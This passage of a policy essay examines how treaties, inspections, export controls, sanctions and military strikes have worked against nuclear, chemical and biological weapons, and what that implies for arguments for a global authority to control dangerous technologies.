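The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The five promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

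Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. Each government declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements and with records from seals and cameras at its plants. For two decades, they looked almost only at declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been working on a bomb at undeclared sites. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. The agreement is voluntary, and more than 140 countries have brought it into force.

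President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, with about 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then joined in 1991. North Korea is the only country to have joined as a non-nuclear state and later built a bomb.

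*No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation. It is hard to say how large that role was, because several countries that could have built a bomb had an American promise of protection, and others found the cost too high. The treaty probably helped by letting governments that gave up the option see that their neighbours had done the same.

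North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from its plants and concluded that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, suspended the decision, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its reactor in return for aid. That deal broke down in 2002. The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal under this clause in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads.

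Inspectors had raised the alarm 14 years before North Korea's nuclear test. Nobody was willing to use enough force to stop the programme, because Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery and a war could have destroyed it. A global authority that tried to stop the programme by force would have faced the same risk.

Still, the treaty survived North Korea's holdout. South Korea and Japan could both build nuclear weapons but have remained members, partly because the United States has promised to defend them. North Korea's bombs endanger its neighbours, but they do not spread by themselves, and its rulers know that using them would probably be suicidal. A pathogen released by the apocalyptic residual would spread by itself, and the prospect of their own deaths would not deter them from releasing it.

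The treaty is now under strain from more than a single holdout. Its members meet every five years to review it and can adopt a final document only by consensus. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and May 2026 all failed to produce one. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time. In 2026 it was Iran. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the members hostage, while the Iranian delegate complained that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

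The lack of a document has no direct effect on inspections, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that members' legal obligations remain. The greater danger is that members lose faith in the treaty's bargain. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says other states agreed to do without nuclear weapons on the understanding that the nuclear powers would move towards disarmament, and those powers are now modernizing their arsenals. In November 2026 the chairman of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that bills to leave the treaty were ready for quick passage if the country's leaders decided to leave, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. If Iran left and built a bomb, Saudi Arabia might follow, and a chain of departures could destroy the treaty, even though it survived North Korea's.

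The NPT binds only governments, so it helps against small groups such as terrorists only indirectly. A government that has to account to inspectors for its uranium and plutonium is more likely to notice a theft. The IAEA has recorded more than 4,000 incidents since 1993 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was lost, stolen or otherwise out of control. Very few involved material that could be used in a bomb, and most of those involved tiny amounts. The world could withstand thousands of these lapses because making a bomb takes kilograms of such material.

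### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has nearly 190 members but no inspectors. Members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many send none. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request. No government used this procedure until 2022, when Russia made accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. The Council declined to investigate.

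The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and became its worst known violator. Soon after signing it in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes that concealed part of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

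President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The visits petered out within a few years, and foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories. The American government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence laboratories. The first objection has some merit. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a small stock of a living organism can quickly become a large one, so inspectors can't detect cheating by looking for missing material, as they can with plutonium. A working group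 has been discussing verification again since 2023, but the convention still has no inspectorate.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived the Soviet violation. No government today claims a right to biological weapons, so a government that cheats has to hide its programme from the world and from many of its own citizens, and any scientist who knows about it might defect. But the convention's survival is a poor measure of success when a pathogen could kill billions. The Soviet programme ran for about 15 years before anyone outside knew its scale. The world was protected in those years because Soviet officials guarded their stocks fairly well and chose not to use them, and the convention did not ensure that they would do either.

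### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectorate that the biological treaty lacks. Its 193 member states must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they own. Staff from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch the destruction and inspect a few hundred chemical plants a year. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state at short notice, but none ever has. Egypt and North Korea have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

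Eight countries declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totaling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. The convention may be the most successful disarmament treaty, since governments gave up an entire class of weapon and let foreign inspectors confirm it. It helped that generals had never found chemical weapons very useful against troops with masks, and that the old shells leaked.

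Destroying a country's declared stockpile can still leave it able to carry out chemical attacks, as happened in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of civilians. It declared some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed them all by the middle of 2014. Investigators later found that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017 and dropped chlorine on several towns. The declaration never included chlorine because it is an ordinary industrial chemical that becomes a weapon only when used as one.

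Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that was identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2018 the members of the OPCW voted by a large majority to let the organization identify them itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote. None of this stopped the Assad government, which fell to rebels in December 2024. Its successors have let inspectors search for what it hid, and the OPCW believes more than 100 sites may be relevant.

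As with North Korea, Syria's violation did not lead the other members to rearm. But Syria's weapons killed Syrians and did not put other governments in danger. The case is therefore some evidence that treaties are robust, but it involves a weapon for which the first premise of the argument for compulsion, that harm in one country reaches the others, does not hold.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member government to make chemical weapons a crime at home. Islamic State ignored such laws when it controlled parts of Iraq and Syria, and OPCW investigators found that it attacked the Syrian town of Marea with mustard gas in 2015. A group with territory, money, laboratories and no government to stop it is close to the worst case, yet the group's chemical weapons killed far fewer people than its guns and bombs.

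### An order to every state

In early 2004 the public learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through a network of private companies. Some of these companies had broken no law in the countries where they operated. That April, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw the acquisition or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by non-state groups. It also requires them to account for and guard the relevant materials and control their export.

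This is almost exactly what is needed, according to the argument about uncontrolled countries, and it required no new treaty. The UN Charter obliges all members to carry out decisions of this kind, so the order binds even countries that never joined the weapons treaties or would have refused if asked. Pakistan, then on the Security Council, questioned the Council's right to legislate for the whole world but voted in favour.

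Checks on compliance are much weaker. Governments report on their own laws to a Council committee that has a small group of experts and no inspectors. More than 180 states have sent at least one report. The committee's reviews have found that many states still have large gaps, especially in their controls on biological materials. The committee can arrange help for governments that ask, but it cannot impose penalties itself. The Council has extended its mandate to November 2032.

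A rule on small groups and weapons of mass destruction already binds all states. But poor or divided countries lack officials who can enforce it, and there is no good way to tell whether other countries are trying to. Another order would not solve either problem. Wealthy states could pay for the officials, but an unwilling government could refuse the inspectors needed to check its efforts.

### Smallpox

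When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was endemic in about 30 countries and still killing around two million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Barrett treats the campaign as the best example of a weakest-link problem solved by consent.

He explains that governments had unusually good incentives to eradicate smallpox, and none wanted to keep it. Even countries without the disease had to go on vaccinating people and checking travellers until it had disappeared everywhere, because it could return from abroad. They therefore gained from helping the last countries finish. A country that was still infected when all the others were free of smallpox would protect its own people by eliminating it.

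The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million. The infected countries paid around two thirds, and foreign donors paid the rest. The campaign went ahead despite the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, ran the programme.

Teams stopped smallpox without vaccinating everyone, by finding outbreaks, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. In India, more than 100,000 health workers went from house to house, showing people pictures of the rash and offering rewards for reporting a case. Some people were vaccinated without their consent, even though their governments had agreed to the campaign. The historian Paul Greenough has documented teams in South Asia breaking into homes and vaccinating people by force. WHO could not have forced its way into Ethiopia or Somalia,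 so it depended on their governments' cooperation. Ethiopia's government at first wanted to concentrate on malaria, and WHO's teams later had to work amid several armed conflicts. Somali officials concealed cases before asking for help, and the country recorded more than 3,000 in 1977.

Smallpox had weaknesses that a destructive technology may lack. The rash was easy to recognize, the virus had no animal host, and one dose of a heat-stable vaccine gave years of protection. Polio is harder to find because most infected people have no symptoms. The campaign against it missed its target of eradication by 2000, and decades of work have cut cases by more than 99 per cent without ending them. The remaining cases are in places where governments are weakest or least willing to cooperate. By 2025 the wild virus survived only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where militants have killed vaccinators and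 the Taliban have restricted house-to-house visits.

Eradication also ends once the last country succeeds, whereas a dangerous technique has to be controlled every year for as long as people remember how to use it. Even eradicating smallpox created a reason to cheat, because the virus became a better weapon as populations lost their immunity. The Soviet Union, which had done much to eradicate the disease, was producing the virus in quantity.

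### Experiments on cooperation

Economists have tested in the laboratory how well people solve such problems without anyone to compel them. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put 107 American students into groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, every student privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort. The payment in dollars was

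0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Everybody wanted the whole group to choose 7, and nobody gained by choosing less than the others, so the only risk in choosing 7 was that someone else would choose a lower number.

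In the first round, about a third of the students chose 7. By the tenth, 72 per cent chose 1, and the lowest number in every group was 1. Pairs who played together repeatedly did much better, and most settled on 7. Group size explains much of the difference, because choosing 7 is worthwhile only if all the other players choose it too. If each of them is 95 per cent likely to do so, the chance that they all will is 95 per cent in a pair, 49 per cent in a group of 15, and about 1 in 19,000 in a group of 193, the number of states.

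The students could not talk to one another, and later experiments show that this mattered. Blume and Ortmann (2007) found that groups of nine usually reached high effort when the players could first announce what they meant to do, even though the announcements were not binding. Weber (2006) started with pairs and added players one at a time, after showing them how the group had done so far. Some of his groups were still cooperating well when they had grown to 12, whereas groups that started out that large always failed. Both results support the way treaties often develop, with declarations first and a core of willing members that others join later.

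Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a different problem, in which a group has to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but they were free to break the pledges.

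When the students knew the threshold, most groups reached it. If nine members each contribute 15 chips, the tenth can save €5 by withholding his five expensive chips, but he then loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. The threat of catastrophe therefore gave members a reason to keep their pledges. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

Cooperation collapsed when the students knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Every number in that range was equally likely, so each additional chip within it reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the student who contributed the chip, and he also got 5 cents back, so he paid €1 for a benefit of 20 cents, while the ten students together gained €2. Each student therefore did best by leaving the expensive chips to the others, whatever he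 had pledged. In a follow-up published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was and found a fairly sharp dividing line between cooperation and collapse. Reducing the uncertainty slightly helped only if it brought the group across that line.

This bodes badly for controlling future technologies, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or several hundred. A government deciding whether to spend more on policing its laboratories does not know how much policing would be enough to prevent devastation, so it can tell itself that the extra money would probably make no difference. Scientists may be able to reduce this uncertainty once a technology exists, but they can hardly do so before anyone has discovered it.

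Student groups are a poor guide to how often states would succeed. The students were equals with a few euros at stake, and they could neither punish nor pay one another. States deal with each other for decades, employ professional negotiators and can offer aid or restrict trade. But no student wanted the catastrophe, doubted that it was real or faced an election. The experiments are more useful for showing which conditions matter. Other things being equal, small groups, communication and a known threshold made cooperation easier, and there is no obvious reason to expect the reverse for governments.

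### Years to negotiate, days to act

Bostrom's objection that treaties take too long would hold even if every government could eventually be persuaded. In a bad case, he writes, the time available to get controls working after a destructive technique appears "could be as short as hours or days". Controls might even have to be working before the technique appears, if people would deny the danger until it was too late or if explaining the danger would reveal how to use the technique.

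He points to the Cold War. Everyone accepted that nuclear war was possible and would be terrible, and the superpowers could have greatly reduced the risk by scrapping most of their weapons. He says that decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. That is a little harsh, since the number of warheads has fallen by more than four fifths from a peak of around 70,000. But the peak came some 40 years after Hiroshima, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising again.

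The table shows how long governments took over several agreements, counting from the start of formal talks.

| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1971 | 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | 1997 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 |
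| Inspections for the biological convention | 1995 | Abandoned in 2001 | Never |
| Resolution 1540 | 2003 | 2004 | 2004 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2022 | 2025, without a key annex | Not yet |

The treaties that came into force took between five and 17 years. Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a success. Every country eventually joined, partly because members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. But chemists had published their warning in 1974, 15 years before the protocol took effect. That delay was tolerable for ozone depletion but would be too long for an epidemic.

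The Pandemic Agreement is the most recent test, and the circumstances were very favourable because every government had just lived through Covid-19. WHO's members adopted the main text in May 2025, but only by postponing the most contentious details, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). Those details concern how quickly countries must share samples and genetic data from new pathogens, and what they get in return.

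Wealthy countries want a database that scientists can use immediately, as they did when Chinese researchers published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020. Poorer countries received the vaccines developed from such data late, so they want guarantees before they share, and some propose a closed database whose users would have to sign contracts with WHO. Each side has something the other needs, so a bargain ought to be possible, but neither trusts the other to deliver in an emergency.

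In nine rounds of talks between July 2025 and November 2026, WHO members failed to agree on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. They had meant to finish by May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries cannot ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026), and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect. The United States has left WHO. The chemical weapons treaty took longer to negotiate than the Pandemic Agreement has so far, though a weapons ban might generally be quicker because it leaves less to share out.

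Governments could reply that they can agree on rules for a danger before they know what it is. The Biological Weapons Convention already covers any organism made or kept for hostile purposes, so it would ban a weapon based on a discovery that nobody has yet made. It would not cover a biologist who made a mirror bacterium out of curiosity. The Security Council can also act quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime.

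A treaty can be slow to update even when it has a procedure for doing so. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of substances subject to declaration and inspection. Members agreed in November 2019 to add Novichoks to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

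Somebody must also decide when the emergency rules take effect. If the decision requires consensus, as at the NPT's review conferences, one government can block it. If a majority or a single official can decide for all members, they have created a small global authority, though by consent and for one purpose. A country that expects to be the target of its decisions can refuse to join.

Agreeing in advance therefore answers the legal part of Bostrom's objection, but most of what he wants ready beforehand is practical capacity. A government cannot begin tracking every DNA order within a week unless the companies already keep records and officials already know what to look for. Training and equipping those officials takes years with or without a global authority. Members of a treaty could fund and check that work, but they would have to start long before they could be sure they needed it.

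### Scarce materials and common ones

Treaties have mostly succeeded when they involved something scarce that people could count or guard. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to process it. A chemical arsenal takes up warehouses. The smallpox virus naturally infected only people, and since the 1980s WHO has known of stocks in just two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. States can make biological weapons from small samples in ordinary-looking buildings, and members have found the Biological Weapons Convention the hardest treaty to verify.

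The weapons treaties were also mainly meant to restrain governments. Other states know where to find a government and can make its citizens suffer by cutting off its trade or bombing its cities, and a government usually wants to survive. A few people in a rented house have no treaty obligations, may not care about survival, and are restrained only by their own country's police.

Before its attack on the Tokyo subway, Aum Shinrikyo built a chemical plant in Japan, a stable, wealthy country that was obeying all its treaties. The police did not stop the cult in time. The attack killed 13 people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. The cult had also tried for years to make biological weapons and failed to kill anybody with them. The difficulty of the work, which no treaty had created, limited the damage.

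Bostrom notes two weaknesses in existing controls on dangerous pathogens. The rules vary widely between countries, so a would-be attacker can look for the laxest, and most of them cover samples of organisms, although information is becoming the greater concern. Resolution 1540 addresses the differences between countries in principle. Information is harder to control, because a government can lock up a sample and record who handles it but can't recall a method once thousands of people have read it.

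Fifty years without a biological catastrophe is encouraging but weak evidence that the present arrangements are safe. Even with an annual risk of nearly 6 per cent, the world would have had about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long. And if the main protection has been the difficulty of making biological weapons, the past risk is a poor guide to the risk once making them is easy.

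Treaties on technologies that still depend on scarce inputs have worked better than the argument for a global authority suggests, even when some states refused to join. A treaty could, for example, require DNA synthesis companies to follow a common standard for screening customers and orders. Once anyone could make the same DNA at home, the treaty would be only as effective as each country's police were at enforcing it.

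## Control by some states over the rest

If a government refuses to join a treaty, other countries may still refuse to sell it equipment, put tariffs on its exports, search ships bound for its ports or bomb its factories. None of this requires the target's consent or a world authority. If a few capable states could keep a dangerous technology out of every uncontrolled country this way, the world would get much of the protection a global authority is meant to provide, without having to create one.

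### Refusing to sell

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for future sales. The meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

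*Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (IAEA, 2026) contains the group's own description of its rules. A company that wants to export nuclear equipment needs a licence from its own government. If the item is on a "trigger list" of things designed specially for nuclear use, that government asks the buyer's government for formal assurances. Since 1992 it has also been supposed to refuse the sale to any country that isn't a recognized nuclear-weapon state unless international inspections cover all of that country's nuclear activities. A second list covers industrial goods that also have nuclear uses, such as certain machine tools and lasers. When one government refuses a licence, it tells the others so that the buyer can't just go to another supplier. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organization, calls this a "no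 undercut" policy.

The rules are not legally binding, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Members have tightened the rules after buyers evaded them. In the early 1990s they learned that a member of the NPT had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to make listed ones. The group's document doesn't name the country, but the description fits Iraq. Members added the second list in 1992 and, in 2004, a "catch-all" rule that provides for governments to control any unlisted item that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

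The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Western companies had legally sold Iraq many of the ingredients. The group's 42 countries and the European Union now require licences to export listed chemicals, pathogens and equipment such as large fermenters. China and Russia are not members.

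The more suppliers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will fill a disguised order. Suppose that each supplier spots and refuses such an order 99 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that all of them refuse is 95 per cent with five suppliers, 61 per cent with 50, and less than 1 per cent with 500. Sharing refusals improves these odds, but only among suppliers that belong to the group.

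### Making it costly to stay out

In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and in 1993 they stopped exporting the chemicals to those countries. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out but met the agreement's limits could be exempted from these restrictions.

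Suppose phasing out the chemicals would cost a country $100 million a year, and its trade in them and in products containing them earns $300 million. Once more than a third of that trade is with members, joining is cheaper than staying out. Each new member then raises the cost of staying out for the rest. Members also offered money, and India and China joined only after governments agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs.

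The economist William Nordhaus studied whether trade penalties could do the same for climate change. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he imagined a club whose members keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods. He divided the world into 15 regions and modelled which would find it worthwhile to join. No stable club cut emissions more than minimally without the tariff, but with a small one, a large and stable club made deep cuts. When the target price was $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 a ton even a 10 per cent tariff left some outside.

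The threat of a tariff is credible because a modest tariff, unlike most severe punishments, can benefit the countries that impose it. But it can't outweigh a large cost of joining. Bostrom's surveillance scheme, at $140 per person a year, would cost about 0.3 per cent of income in a country with an average income of $50,000, but 14 per cent in one with an average of $1,000. If the poorer country exported a fifth of what it produced and paid a 5 per cent tariff on all its exports, the tariff would cost it only about 1 per cent of its income. It would do better to pay the tariff than to join, unless the club paid for the surveillance. A trade club could more easily spread a cheap control, such as requiring DNA companies to check their customers.

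Nordhaus's club can also succeed while a few small countries stay out, but controls on a pathogen might fail in that case if a single release is enough to spread it. The countries that trade least also have the least to lose from a tariff.

### Intercepting cargoes and imposing sanctions

In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them. No law forbade the sale, so the United States let the ship continue. Five months later, President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which more than 100 governments have since agreed in principle to help intercept weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods.

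The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget of its own. An intelligence service first has to learn that a cargo is suspicious. Officials then look for a government with legal power over the ship, such as that of the country where it is registered or where it will next dock, and ask it to search the ship. The United States has agreements with Panama, Liberia and several other countries where many owners register their ships. If one of these countries doesn't respond to a request within a few hours, the Americans may generally board. The United States has no such agreement with North Korea, and China has never endorsed the initiative.

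Sanctions can restrict much more of a country's trade than a search of one cargo. The Security Council has sanctioned North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, and in 2017 it banned most of the country's exports. North Korea has kept building warheads while trading mainly with China and, more recently, selling shells to Russia. Sanctions can achieve more against a country that wants to trade, as they did with Iran. After several years of heavy sanctions on its oil and banks, Iran agreed in 2015 to give up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and accept closer inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran then began to exceed the agreement's limits. A country has little reason to give anything up if sanctions will return even when it complies.

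### The Khan network

The businessmen who worked with A. Q. Khan are the best-known private sellers to have evaded supplier controls. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to a European uranium enrichment company. He copied designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and took the copies to Pakistan in 1975. His agents then bought equipment in Europe and North America, often ordering parts instead of finished machines because export rules covered fewer of the parts. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could do little about these purchases, since it was inactive from 1978 to 1991.

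Around 1987 the network began selling as well. Iran was its first known customer and bought centrifuge designs and parts at a meeting in Dubai. North Korea later received centrifuges, perhaps in a deal that also involved missiles. Libya, which began buying in 1997, wanted an entire enrichment plant. It received 20 complete centrifuges, parts for about 200 more, and a warhead design, and it ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced model.

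The businessmen spread the work among countries so that few of the people involved could tell what they were making. A factory in Malaysia machined centrifuge parts, which required no licence under Malaysian law. Workshops in Turkey supplied electrical equipment, and a company in South Africa built a system for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges. Swiss, German and British engineers and traders organized much of the production. Most shipments passed through Dubai, where front companies concealed their destination.

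American and British intelligence eventually penetrated the network, partly through a Swiss engineer inside it. In October 2003 they learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying parts from Dubai to Libya. The owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. Another container of parts from Turkey stayed on board and reached Libya the following March. By then Libya had publicly given up its weapons programmes after secret negotiations with Britain and the United States. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest but never allowed foreign investigators to question him.

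The network had been selling for about 16 years. Governments were slow to stop it partly because they had other priorities. A group of strong states can ignore a danger for as long as its leading member finds it convenient. American officials knew in the 1980s that Pakistan was working on a bomb, but they also needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet Union. Presidents certified each year until 1989 that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, so that aid to Pakistan could continue.

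Even so, Libya spent six years and tens of millions of dollars without building a working enrichment plant. It had the designs, but it lacked thousands of precisely made parts and people who knew how to assemble them. The parts had to be made in factories and shipped through ports and across borders, and any of these steps could expose the scheme. If the warhead design had been enough to make a bomb from common materials, the network could have sold it quickly, and stopping the *BBC China* would not have kept Libya from building a bomb.

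The designs outlasted the network. Swiss investigators later found digital copies of warhead plans on computers belonging to some of its members. The Swiss government destroyed its copies, but others may exist. Iran learned to build centrifuges itself, and the basic model at its Natanz plant is a version of the design it bought in Dubai.

### Common ingredients and selective compliance

Supplier controls therefore have the best chance when a technology needs an input that is scarce, easy to notice and available from only a few suppliers who are willing to cooperate. Centrifuge parts met these conditions imperfectly, and controls on them delayed proliferation. Bostrom's hypothetical weapon made from glass, metal and batteries would need no input that suppliers could withhold. Some dangerous biological techniques may fall in between, as long as people still need specialized equipment or DNA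 made to order.

Export controls also do little about a buyer in the supplier's own country. Japan was a founding member of the Australia Group, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese organization, bought chemicals in Japan through front companies. A group of capable states trying to control such a technology would have to police buyers within their own borders as well as the countries outside the group.

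Tabarrok objects that restrictions fall mainly on people who were never dangerous. He gives the example of a ban on laser enrichment that peaceful companies obey and hostile governments ignore. He fears that controls will speed up violent uses of a technology relative to peaceful ones. Imprecise rules may also hold back countermeasures, as when restrictions on pathogens slow vaccine development.

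The share of dangerous projects can rise even while their number falls. Suppose 95 harmless projects and five dangerous ones use a technique, and a ban stops 90 of the harmless ones but only one of the dangerous ones. Dangerous projects then make up 44 per cent of the total instead of 5 per cent, but their number has fallen from five to four. The ban has made the world safer unless the 90 harmless projects would have provided at least as much protection as stopping the one dangerous project did.

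Tabarrok's objection is weaker against supplier controls than against a ban on using the technology. GE and Hitachi might sell the equipment as well as use it, and if only law-abiding companies can make it, their obedience keeps it from North Korea. Peaceful buyers can still obtain nuclear equipment if they accept inspectors. But once a hostile government can make the equipment itself, his objection applies in full, because further restrictions burden everyone else and hardly affect that government.

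### Destroying the programme by force

States can also attack facilities that they failed to keep another country from acquiring. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

The raid ended that route to a bomb but may have made Iraq more determined to build one. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no firm commitment to building weapons before the attack. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein approved a secret programme to enrich uranium, with far more staff and money. French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to make plutonium at Osirak, but they missed the secret programme until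 the Gulf War of 1991. Without the raid, Saddam might still have sought a bomb. Nor does a government always start again after such an attack. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and there is no good evidence that Syria rebuilt its programme before civil war broke out in 2011.

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that it had hidden weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors had returned four months earlier and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. After the invasion, an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed well over 100,000 people. It also weakened control over Iraq's remaining nuclear material. Looters entered the country's unguarded main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and tipped out uranium to use the barrels. Islamic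 State grew out of the insurgency against the occupation and later used mustard gas in Syria.

The attacks on Iran are the most recent test. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The two countries began another war against Iran on 28 February 2026. By one measure, the bombing has worked. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025. The US director of national intelligence at the time had reached a similar conclusion earlier that year.

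But nobody outside Iran knows where all its enriched uranium is. According to the news agency JNS, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent before the first attack, potentially enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Fakti.bg's *IAEA* reports that inspectors left at the end of June 2025 and have not resumed normal inspections. The day before the bombing began, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*.

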